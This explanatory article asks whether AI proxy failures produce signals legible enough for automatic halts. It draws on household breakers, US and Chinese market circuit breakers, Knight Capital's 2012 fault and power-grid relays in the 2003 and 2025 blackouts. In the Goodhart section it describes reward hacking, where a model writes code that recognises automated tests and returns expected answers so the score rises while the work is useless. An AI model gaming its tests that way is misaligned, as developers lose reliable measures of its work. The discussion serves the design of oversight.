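# Do AI Proxy Failures Give a Signal Clear and Fast Enough to Trigger an Automatic Halt?

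## What does a circuit breaker need from the signal it watches?

A circuit breaker is a device or rule that halts a system automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set line. The most familiar one sits in the electrical panel of a house and cuts the power when too much current flows through a wire. Stock exchanges halt trading after steep price falls, and relays on power grids disconnect lines on readings of current, voltage or frequency. Some proposals would put similar devices on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, to stop a system that scores well on a measure while failing at the job behind it. Such a device can work only if the failure produces something for it to read. (A 2024 technique for altering a model's internal representations also goes by the name "circuit breakers", and is a different thing.)

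### The parts of a breaker

Every breaker has four parts. The trip signal is the quantity it watches, and the threshold is the value at which it acts. The action is what the breaker then does to the system. The reset is what has to happen before the system runs again. Weinmann summarizes nearly all electrical protection as "If THIS, then THIS" in *What you need to know about miniature circuit breaker trip curves*, an article for the manufacturer ABB.

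In a household breaker, the trip signal is current, measured in amperes (A). Current heats a wire, and too much heat damages the insulation and can start a fire. In *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*, US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) engineers Lee, Trotta and King describe two elements inside the breaker that respond to the same current at very different speeds.

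The slow element is a strip of two bonded metals that bends as it warms. It protects against overload, when the appliances on a circuit together draw more current than the wire can safely carry. The strip's response depends on the square of the current multiplied by time, so doubling the current heats it about four times as fast. Under the US standard, a breaker rated at 15 A must open within two minutes at 30 A and within an hour at 20.25 A. That is slow, but an overloaded wire also takes time to become dangerous.

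A short circuit does not allow that much time. When two conductors touch, the current jumps at once, and a magnetic element trips the breaker within milliseconds, typically at 8 to 12 times the rated current. Whichever element responds, it releases a latch and a spring drives the contacts apart, stopping the current.

Somebody has to push a lever to reset the breaker. If it closed by itself while the fault remained, the harm would start again. The older fuse had no reset and had to be replaced once it melted. Lee and colleagues note that some householders whose fuses blew often, or who had run out of spares, bypassed them. Where the stakes are higher, regulators deliberately make the reset harder. Under the US rules on reactor licences, in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, an operator whose reactor has exceeded a safety limit must shut it down, find the cause and wait for the Nuclear Regulatory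 Commission (NRC) to authorise a restart.

### Four tests for a legible signal

Many quantities change when something goes wrong, but few would make a good trip signal. A legible signal passes four tests. The breaker can measure it directly, can read it by rule without judgement, and gets it before most of the harm is done, and the signal rarely has an innocent cause.

Current is a direct signal of an overloaded wire because the current itself heats the wire. Reviewers of reactor designs apply the same standard of directness. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), a system that protects against loss of coolant flow would normally take its signal from flow sensors. A designer may use pump speed or pressure instead, but must then verify that the substitute validly represents the flow "for all events". This condition is hard to meet because a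 pump can turn at full speed while a blocked pipe restricts the flow.

A signal that can be read by rule, like the bending strip in a circuit breaker, doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. A smell of burning is often a good sign of trouble in the wiring, but someone has to be home to notice it and decide what it means. The NRC expects a reactor's safety system to start protective action automatically, and lets designers rely on a human operator only where they can justify it.

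The federal rule for reactors says that where a variable has a safety limit, the operator must choose a trip setting at which automatic action will correct the situation before the variable exceeds that limit. The setting therefore has to be far enough short of the limit to give the instruments and machinery time to respond.

Household breakers fail this test for arcing, a common fault in which electricity discharges across a gap or through damaged insulation. An arc can reach several thousand degrees Celsius, and CPSC's *Preventing Home Fires* (2012) warns that a fire may already have begun by the time an ordinary breaker opens. Some arcs never trip the breaker. When a wire that feeds an appliance breaks and sparks across the gap, the appliance still keeps the current below the breaker's rating while the spark heats whatever is near it. Breakers therefore fail the test of directness too,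 because current is a poor measure of heat at a spark, even though it is a good measure of heat along a wire.

Innocent causes are a common problem in protection engineering. Lee and colleagues recorded an air conditioner that ran at 12 A but drew a peak of 80 A for about 0.15 seconds as its compressor started. A set of lamps totalling 1,800 watts peaked at 150 A when switched on. Neither surge was a fault. Such surges don't trip the slow element, because they end before its strip warms, but they do trip the fast element unless its threshold is high enough. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, teaching material on industrial safety systems, give the example of a fire detector that responds to reflected sunlight as if it were a flame. A welder's torch, whose flame is real but harmless, can set off the same detector. Hardly any signal is free of innocent causes,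 which is why the word "seldom" is in the test. How rare they need to be depends on how much harm a needless halt would do.

### False trips and missed trips

A breaker can fail in two ways. A false trip is a halt that nothing warranted. A missed trip is a harmful event that did not set off the breaker.

False trips can do harm even though they leave the system stopped. Lundteigen and Rausand list lost production, stress on equipment from stopping and starting, hazards during the restart, and operators losing confidence in the protection. In some settings the false trip can itself cause an accident, as when an airbag inflates without a crash in a moving car.

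For a given signal, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. In a 1992 study, the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories measured how much current a short circuit could draw at 1,590 sockets in 80 homes. Lee and colleagues use the results to show which short circuits the fast element would catch at different thresholds.

| Threshold of the fast element | Sockets where a short circuit would trip it | Sockets where it would miss | False trips from start-up surges |
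|---|---|---|---|
| 75 A | 100% | 0% | Most likely |
| 150 A | 84% | 16% | Less likely |
| 195 A | 69% | 31% | Least likely |

The slow element may still catch what the fast one misses, but an intermittent fault often does not last long enough to warm the strip. At the end of a six-foot appliance cord, the 195 A setting would catch a short circuit at only 56% of locations, fewer than at the socket. Manufacturers nevertheless set the fast element of ordinary household breakers between 140 and 225 A, because customers will not put up with a breaker that opens whenever the air conditioning starts. Weinmann describes the same compromise in breakers sold by letter grade, where the more sensitive grades protect the circuit better but stop the machinery more often. Type B trips at 3 to 5 times its rated current, type C at 5 to 10 times and type D at 10 to 20 times.

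Every row of the table has at least one of the two errors, and so would any threshold between the rows. The arc-fault circuit interrupter, which manufacturers began selling in the late 1990s, improved on this by examining the shape of the current as well as its size. Harmless arcs, such as those inside an electric motor, repeat with every cycle of the mains, while dangerous ones are irregular. The US standard requires the device to trip if eight half-cycles of arcing occur within half a second. According to Lee and colleagues, this lowers the effective threshold for arcs to 70 A without adding false trips. Early models passed more than 25 of the CPSC's tests for unwanted tripping, but they could not detect a glowing connection, a loose joint that overheats without sparking, unless an arc or a leak to ground accompanied it.

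Adding more sensors of the same kind gives limited protection against false trips, because a single cause can set off all of them. Suppose that each of three detectors gives a false alarm once in ten years, that one in twenty of those alarms comes from a defect common to all three, and that repairs take a day. If any single detector can halt the plant, Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas give a false trip about every three years. If two must agree, the interval grows to nearly 200 years, and almost all the remaining false trips come from the common defect. However, two dead detectors are now enough to cause a missed trip, instead of three. Requiring agreement also doesn't prevent a false trip when sunlight sets off all three detectors.

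### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

Electrical engineers can measure the quantity they worry about. People who manage schools or train AI systems mostly can't directly measure what they want from the system, which is called the target. They instead manage or train the system to raise something they can measure, called a proxy.

A school's target is learning, and its usual proxy is a test score. A teacher who drills pupils in test technique can raise their scores without adding much to what they know. Similarly, developers who want an AI model to write working software may reward it during training for each automated test its code passes. If the model writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, training reinforces that behaviour, and the score rises even though the code is useless for anything else.

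Both cases can lead to proxy divergence, in which the proxy keeps rising while the target stalls or falls. When an AI system causes this divergence by exploiting a flaw in how its developers score it, the behavior is usually called reward hacking.

The general pattern bears the name of the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy. Goodhart's law, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote it, holds that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The blog post Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* credits the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy in the terms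 used here.)

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms, and the simplest needs no bad behaviour by anyone. Let the proxy M equal the target G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

Choosing whatever has the highest M then selects partly for high G and partly for lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate who scores ten points above average on M can be expected to be only five points above average on G. This gap occurs with every inexact measure and widens as selection gets stricter. G still rises, but more slowly than M, so this is not yet proxy divergence.

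The other mechanisms can make the target stall or fall. Heavy optimisation can push a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. The manager's own intervention can also break the link, as when a teacher alters the grades, or somebody with different aims can exploit the measure. A common example of such exploitation, perhaps only a legend, is that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

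The cobra story also shows why it is hard to fit a breaker to this kind of failure. Officials could count dead cobras directly, by rule and without delay, but the obvious, innocent explanation for a rising count was that the hunters were doing well. A count of live cobras would have revealed the scheme, but nobody had one. Manheim and Garrabrant build this limitation into their formal model, in which the person in charge can act only on the proxy, not on the goal. A breaker for proxy divergence has to detect a gap between the proxy and the goal, even though its owner can usually measure only the proxy.

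### Why an automatic halt comes into it

Repairing a flawed proxy takes time. The correction lag is the time between the first exploitation of a proxy's flaw and its repair, and during that time the system keeps doing whatever the flawed proxy rewards. If the harm builds at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the lag. Some people argue that Goodhart failures are tolerable because every proxy has flaws and people find and repair them, as when a school changes a test, a developer fixes the scoring, or a government cancels a bounty. A long lag may not matter much where the harm is small or easy to undo.

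An automatic halt is one proposed way to limit the harm where it does matter. Much like a household circuit breaker, it would stop a faulty proxy from doing more damage until somebody can repair it, however long that takes. The breaker is worth having only if it trips well before people would have noticed the problem and stopped the system themselves, and if it doesn't halt sound systems so often that their owners bypass it, like the householders with their fuses.

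## How do stock markets decide when to halt?

US stock exchanges adopted a circuit breaker for the whole market in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in one day. Regulators were also worried by the disorder around the fall. *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), a staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describes how orders swamped the trading systems, exchanges suspended trading without coordinating, and rumours spread that clearing houses had failed. A presidential task force argued that planned halts would be better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The new breaker was meant to give an overwhelmed market a coordinated pause, and regulators noted when they approved it that they were not trying to stop prices from reaching new levels.

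### From the index to the halt

The signal that triggers a halt today is the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large US companies. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) reviews four halts in March 2020 and explains how the mechanism works.

Each morning, a data service shared by the exchanges calculates three thresholds, which are 7%, 13% and 20% below the index's previous close. If the index closed at 3,000, the thresholds are 2,790, 2,610 and 2,400. From the opening of trading at 9:30 a.m., the service receives a new index value every second and compares it with the thresholds. When the index reaches one of them, the service sends an alert, and the exchanges respond with a halt message for every share they list.

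A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The two lower thresholds can each trigger only one halt a day, and neither can trigger one from 3:25 p.m. onwards, so that the market can close normally at 4 p.m. After 15 minutes the halt ends automatically, and the exchanges hold an auction in each share to find a price at which buyers and sellers will trade again.

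The Working Group considered replacing the index with a traded product, such as an S&P 500 futures contract or a fund that holds all 500 shares. It decided against this because a burst of orders can briefly push the price of a single product away from the value of the shares behind it. In December 2020, for example, the price of the largest S&P 500 fund jumped from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second. A similar sudden drop could cause a false trip, whereas an index of 500 prices is much harder to move by accident.

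The drawback of using an index is that somebody has to calculate it. S&P Dow Jones Indices does this separately at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but the Working Group considered the arrangement a single point of failure because one company runs all three. The company said it would arrange for an independent body to calculate the index as well.

The halt was also partly manual in March 2020. CME, the Chicago exchange where S&P 500 futures trade, did not subscribe to the data feed that carries the halt messages. Its staff instead joined a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange opened whenever a halt seemed likely, and they stopped futures trading by hand once they heard the announcement. This took about a minute each time, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

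CME's own limit caused a different problem. Overnight, CME did not let S&P 500 futures trade more than 5% down, and they reached that limit before the stock market opened on three of the four days. Traders could then no longer use futures prices, the best available indicator, to tell whether shares were heading for a 7% fall. CME widened the limit to 7% that October.

### Three decades of moving the threshold

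The first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which in 1988 meant 12% and 19%. By July 1996, share prices had risen so much that the same falls equaled only 4.5% and 7%. The breaker had become more sensitive without anyone deciding that it should, because its thresholds were fixed in points and the index had more than doubled. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but prices kept rising.

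On October 27, 1997, worries about financial turmoil in Asia sent the Dow down 350 points by 2:36 p.m., and the breaker tripped for the first time. The fall was 4.54%, and the market had fallen at least that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 p.m. the Dow was down 550 points, which closed the market for the day. The next day the Dow rose 4.71%.

The SEC's staff interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokers and three mutual fund groups. All the firms thought the first threshold was too low. Few had found a use for the 30-minute pause, which the staff called "benign but of little utility". The staff concluded that the market had been repricing shares in an orderly way and that the early close had been unnecessary, which makes the first halt a false trip.

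In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the point levels with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. These thresholds still applied on May 6, 2010, the day of what is now called the flash crash. That afternoon a computer program was selling futures for a fund manager. CNNMoney (2010), citing the regulators' investigation, reported that the program placed more sell orders as trading volume rose. The Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., then recovered within minutes. Some shares traded at one penny during the crash. The market-wide breaker did not trip because the fall never reached 10%. Even a 10% fall would not have tripped it, since under the 1998 rules the first threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

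A smaller safeguard, CME's automatic check for rapid moves in its futures, did trigger after a sudden 5% drop. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it paused futures trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., after which selling pressure eased and prices began to recover. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. But CME's check measured how fast the price was moving, which was a more useful signal in a 13-minute crash than the distance from the previous day's close.

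The SEC responded first with breakers for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the original rule, a five-minute pause whenever a share's price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2012 the SEC approved the current market-wide thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%, and the S&P 500 replaced the Dow. The Working Group says the industry in effect decided to "split the difference" between levels that had proved too low in 1997 and too high in 2010.

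No drop in the index reached the new thresholds for almost eight years. Then, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the index fell 7% on four days within two weeks.

| Date in 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

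Regulators have had very little data for setting the thresholds. The circuit breaker has tripped on only five days since 1988, and the S&P 500 fell at least 7% during a trading day only 16 times between 1962 and the Working Group's report. Regulators made each change to the thresholds mostly in reaction to the latest mistake.

### A clear number with an unclear meaning

Anyone with the index values can check whether the market has fallen 7%, and a computer can act on that within a second or so. But the size of the fall doesn't show whether traders are panicking or have good reason to think that companies are worth less. On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and bounced back almost at once. On March 12, 2020, the S&P 500 fell by a similar amount and stayed down, because the pandemic had changed what investors expected companies to earn. The circuit breaker halts trading based only on the size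 of the fall, so people have to work out the cause.

Experts still disagree about whether the market needed the March 2020 halts. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey quotes Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, who saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data as the index approached the threshold and thought the market would probably have been fine without a halt. The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market and done no harm. It based this mainly on the fact that quoted prices fluctuated less once trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, has also published research supporting the halts.

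The SEC was less convinced, even though it approved the thresholds permanently. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the SEC accepted that the mechanism had worked as designed and had not appeared to harm the market, but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was hardly any earlier trading to compare with. Prices also tend to be most volatile at the start of the day and to settle later in the morning, with or without a halt. The SEC's reading of the data seems the fairer one.

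Chen would prefer regulators to look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. That would suit the breaker's purpose better, since it exists to deal with disorder, but it is hard to find a measure that a computer can check by a fixed rule. One candidate, on which the SEC asked for views in 2012, is the number of individual shares whose own breakers have tripped. Very few S&P 500 shares had paused before the market-wide halts of March 2020, with three on March 9, one on March 18 and none on the other two days. A breaker that required many paused shares would not have tripped on any of the four days. Nobody has settled whether the market needed to stop on those days, so it is unclear whether such a breaker would have missed four necessary halts or avoided four false ones.

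Stock markets still use price to trigger halts, partly because a needless halt does little harm. A halt after a 7% or 13% fall lasts only 15 minutes, and traders can use the time to work out what is going on. The early close of 1997 was more serious. One firm told the SEC's staff that it had lost over $1 million because it could not close out an options position, and traders warned of far larger losses if trading closed early on a day when many options expired. Under the present rules, only a 20% fall ends trading for the day, and that has not happened since the rules were adopted.

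### When traders see the halt coming

Traders can react to a circuit breaker before it trips, unlike the current in a wire. They know where the threshold is and may sell faster as the market approaches it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how the prospect of a halt could speed up a fall in prices. Investors can't trade during a halt, when important news may be arriving, so some sell beforehand to avoid that risk. The price then has to drop far enough to persuade others to hold the shares while the market is closed. As the price nears the threshold, a halt becomes more likely and the pressure to sell grows, which pushes the price towards the threshold faster.

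Chen and colleagues used the model to compare the same market with and without a breaker. With one, prices were generally lower and became much more volatile near the threshold. In an earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang, simply having a breaker made the price more likely to reach the trigger. Overall, a breaker can leave investors better or worse off.

The paper then tests the model against trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading volume increased and further sharp falls became more likely. The model predicts this pattern, but a market that has already dropped 5% or 6% is likely to be turbulent anyway, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without the circuit breaker. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) examines nine halts in six countries during March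 2020 and also finds that prices moved faster just before the limit. In most of these cases, however, trading volume fell, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to sell.

The halts of 1997 had already given some hints of a magnet effect. The evidence before the first halt was mixed, since the Dow came within seven points of the threshold at 1:59 p.m. and then recovered about 70 points before falling again. Unlike the first threshold, the second would end trading for the day. In the 24 minutes before the market reached it, shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.10% a minute, compared with 0.03% a minute in the run-up to the first halt. Nearly all the firms the SEC's staff interviewed blamed a strong magnet effect. Because the market was already so volatile, the staff said only that there may have been one.

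China used a harsher version of the same design in January 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, a 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day. The breaker tripped at both levels on January 4, its first trading day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that investors rushed to sell before the second halt could lock them in, and that the market reached it only seven minutes after reopening. On January 7, the second halt came one minute after trading resumed, according to DW. Trading that day lasted 14 minutes in total, not counting the pause.

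The Chinese regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, who denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect". Chen argues that a 5% threshold was far too tight because Chinese share prices normally swing more than American ones. The small gap between the two thresholds probably made matters worse, because once the first halt ended, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to keep investors from trading until the next day.

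The US exchanges maintain that their thresholds do not have this problem. The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on March 11, 2020, and 12.18% on March 16, but did not go on to reach the next threshold on either day. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has never approached under the current rules.

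The Working Group's members had a stake in the answer, since they were the exchanges that run the breaker, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body FINRA, and advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. Their two near misses also cannot rule out a magnet effect, because the effect only makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. Chen and colleagues ran a better test by looking at how prices behaved on the way down over seven years. The Working Group does have a good case that the effect in the United States is too weak to produce anything like the Chinese collapse, because the US thresholds are further apart and only the last one closes the market for the day.

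### Knight Capital and the limit that nobody connected

A market-wide circuit breaker can only respond to trouble that shows up in the market as a whole. On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, but a market index was unlikely to reveal the fault.

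Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old program, unused since 2003, that split large orders into smaller ones and used a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the program. When the new service went live, a setting that Knight had reused activated the old program, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

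In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. The two sides nearly cancelled out, so the error was unlikely to move the whole market much in either direction. But in 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

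The clearest signal was inside the firm, where the unwanted positions were building up in a single internal account with a $2 million limit. By the end, the account's positions totaled $6.65 billion, counting purchases and sales together, more than 3,000 times that limit. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight had a signal and a threshold, but it had never linked the limit to a control that would stop new orders.

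Knight relied on people to notice problems. Its main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources. An automatic halt would not have required that information. Before trading began, a system at Knight had also sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the old program, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

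While orders kept going out, the technicians tried to find the fault in the live system. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program on those as well. SEC rules already required brokers to have controls to block orders beyond a preset limit, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups if they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

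## How do power grids tell a fault from heavy use?

Power companies connect a limit to a switch on every high-voltage line, which Knight Capital never did with its own limit. A relay at each end of the line measures the electricity passing through and opens a circuit breaker if the reading crosses its settings. The relay has to distinguish a fault, such as a short circuit through a fallen tree, from heavy use, such as air conditioning on a hot afternoon. Equipment may burn if the relay misses a fault, but if it trips without one, the line's load shifts onto neighbouring lines.

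### Current and time

The simplest relays respond to current, as a household breaker does. Appliances and motors normally limit how much current flows. A short circuit bypasses them, so the current can rise to many times its usual level within a fraction of a second. Customers rarely cause a jump that large by switching things on, so engineers can set a threshold between heavy-use and fault currents.

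A threshold alone is not enough, because several relays stand in a row between the power station and the customer. A short circuit in one street sends a high current through all of them, and if they all tripped at once, the whole town would lose power. Engineers therefore use an inverse-time rule, under which a larger current trips the relay sooner. The "standard inverse" curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission is

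t = 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the time to trip in seconds, I is the current, and the relay starts timing when I exceeds the set current, Is. At twice the set current, 2^0.02 is about 1.014, so the relay trips after 0.14 / 0.014, or about 10 seconds. At ten times the set current, it trips after about 3 seconds. A current 10% above the setting must last more than a minute to trip the relay.

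These times are for a time setting of 1, and the engineer can scale them up or down. Suppose the relay nearest the fault has a time setting of 0.1 and the next one back has 0.2. At ten times the set current, the nearer relay trips after 0.3 seconds and the second would trip after 0.6 seconds. Normally the nearer breaker clears the fault and the second relay resets without tripping. If the nearer breaker sticks, the second relay trips 0.3 seconds after the first.

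Current is a less reliable signal on a large transmission network. A distant fault draws less current than a close one because the wire in between limits the flow, and the current also depends on how many power stations are running. A distant fault at night can draw less current than ordinary demand on a summer afternoon, in which case no single threshold separates the two. Most wind and solar farms make this harder because the electronics connecting them to the grid hold their current close to its normal maximum even during a short circuit.

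### Measuring the distance to a fault

On long lines, engineers use distance relays, which divide voltage by current to get the impedance. Each kilometre of line adds a known amount of impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, but their ratio depends mainly on the length of wire between the relay and the fault.

For example, on a 100-kilometre line with an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre, running at 200,000 volts, an ordinary load of 1,000 amperes gives a reading of 200 ohms. If a short circuit cuts the voltage at the relay to 120,000 volts and raises the current to 6,000 amperes, the reading drops to 20 ohms, which puts the fault 50 kilometres away. With fewer power stations running, the same fault might give 60,000 volts and 3,000 amperes, which is still 20 ohms.

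A distance relay usually has three zones, and the farther a zone reaches, the longer it waits.

| Zone | Typical reach | Typical delay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 80% of the relay's own line | None added | Clears most faults on the line at once |
| 2 | The whole line and a little beyond | 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | Covers the far end of the line |
| 3 | Through the next line as well | 1 to 2 seconds | Backs up the next line's own protection |

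Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line because small measuring errors could otherwise make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. The delays let the relay closest to the fault act first.

Zone 3 is the most likely to trip on a heavy load when there is no fault. If it reaches 200 kilometres in the example, it trips at any reading below 80 ohms. A load of 2,500 amperes when the voltage has sagged to 170,000 volts gives 68 ohms, the same as a short circuit 170 kilometres away. Real relays also use the phase angle, which is the difference in timing between the waves of voltage and current. This angle is normally much smaller for a load than for a short circuit, but the two angles get closer when a line carries a lot of reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work.

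### Dependability and security

Protection engineers judge a relay by its dependability, the likelihood that it trips when it should, and its security, the likelihood that it does not trip when it should not. Security in this sense has nothing to do with guarding against attack.

Engineers have traditionally given priority to dependability because an uncleared short circuit can wreck equipment, while a grid can usually manage without any one line. Zone 3 is an example, since it adds a backup but also more ways to trip by mistake. Tziouvaras (2006), in *Relay Performance During Major System Disturbances*, a conference paper by an engineer at a relay manufacturer, points out that this reasoning has a limit, because grids are built to survive the loss of one major component and most blackouts follow several losses in quick succession. A false trip therefore does little harm on a normal day but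 a great deal when other lines are already out. False trips are also more likely then, because the remaining lines carry more current at a lower voltage.

### August 2003: heavy load that looked like a fault

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to an area of the northeastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it began in Ohio, where high-voltage lines touched trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. Relays correctly disconnected those lines, and the load they had carried moved to other lines.

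At 4:05:57 p.m., a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, although there was no short circuit. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at a depressed voltage, and its reactive power was almost ten times as high as earlier in the day. Together, these conditions lowered the impedance the relay measured into the range that trips it. The task force found that the relay had worked as designed.

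Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped in the same way. Several had zone 2 relays in Michigan that their owners had set to reach more than twice the length of the line, with no added delay for backup. Each trip put more load on the remaining lines, which lowered the impedance their relays measured. From 4:10:36 p.m. the failure spread too fast for anyone to intervene, and within about two and a half minutes much of the region had lost power.

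The task force concluded that these relays "greatly expanded and accelerated" the blackout but did not cause it. It estimated that without the trips, each overloaded line might have held for as long as 20 to 30 minutes before heating enough to sag into something. One smaller Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes that afternoon at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. Operators might have used the extra time to cut off some customers and keep power on for the rest, though the task force acknowledged that no model could determine how long the lines would have lasted. The operators also might not have acted, since they had not dealt with the problem earlier in the afternoon.

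Automatic protection also helped contain the blackout. Line trips separated most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces from the unstable area. Those regions had enough generation to keep running with the help of automatic load shedding, which disconnects blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls too low. A falling frequency is a direct sign of a shortage because generators slow down when demand exceeds supply.

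The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, later adopted PRC-023, a binding standard on relay settings that federal regulators approved in 2010. Its basic criterion bars a relay from tripping at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, even when the voltage has fallen to 85% of normal. The rating is the load the line can carry for about four hours. The standard allows other criteria for lines with particular constraints.

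Suppose the line in the earlier example is rated at 1,500 amperes. Its relay must not trip at 2,250 amperes and 170,000 volts. Ignoring the phase angle, that is an impedance of about 76 ohms, so a zone 3 that trips below 80 ohms would break the rule. The owner could shorten the zone's reach, which would improve security but leave less backup for the next line.

Another solution is a current differential relay, which compares the current entering one end of a line with the current leaving the other. The two should match, however heavy the load, unless current is escaping through a fault in between. Tziouvaras notes that these relays are immune to the power swings that disrupt distance relays during a blackout. However, they need a communication link between the two ends, and they can't provide backup for a neighbouring line.

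### April 2025: a collapse from high voltage

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, followed a different pattern. It was Europe's most severe in over 20 years and, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the first of its kind. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026.

High voltage caused the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Voltage depends largely on reactive power. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and lowers the voltage, while a lightly loaded one produces it and raises the voltage. Spain's wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power, in a fixed proportion to their output. When a plant disconnected, the voltage rose because the grid lost that absorption and because the lines carried less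 load.

In the half hour before the blackout, Spanish operators dealt with two episodes of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung back and forth. They reconnected lines and reduced exports to France, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. It was still within limits at 12:32 p.m. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and the disconnections began. The sequence below combines figures from Bialek and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings.

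| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units drop out, for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, cutting off wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins | Cascade under way |
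| 12:33:21 | Relays open the alternating-current lines to France | Cascade continues |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France trips | Total collapse |

The three largest losses totaled 2,010 MW in 21 seconds. That was about 8% of the demand Spain went on to lose, which Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts at 25,638 MW.

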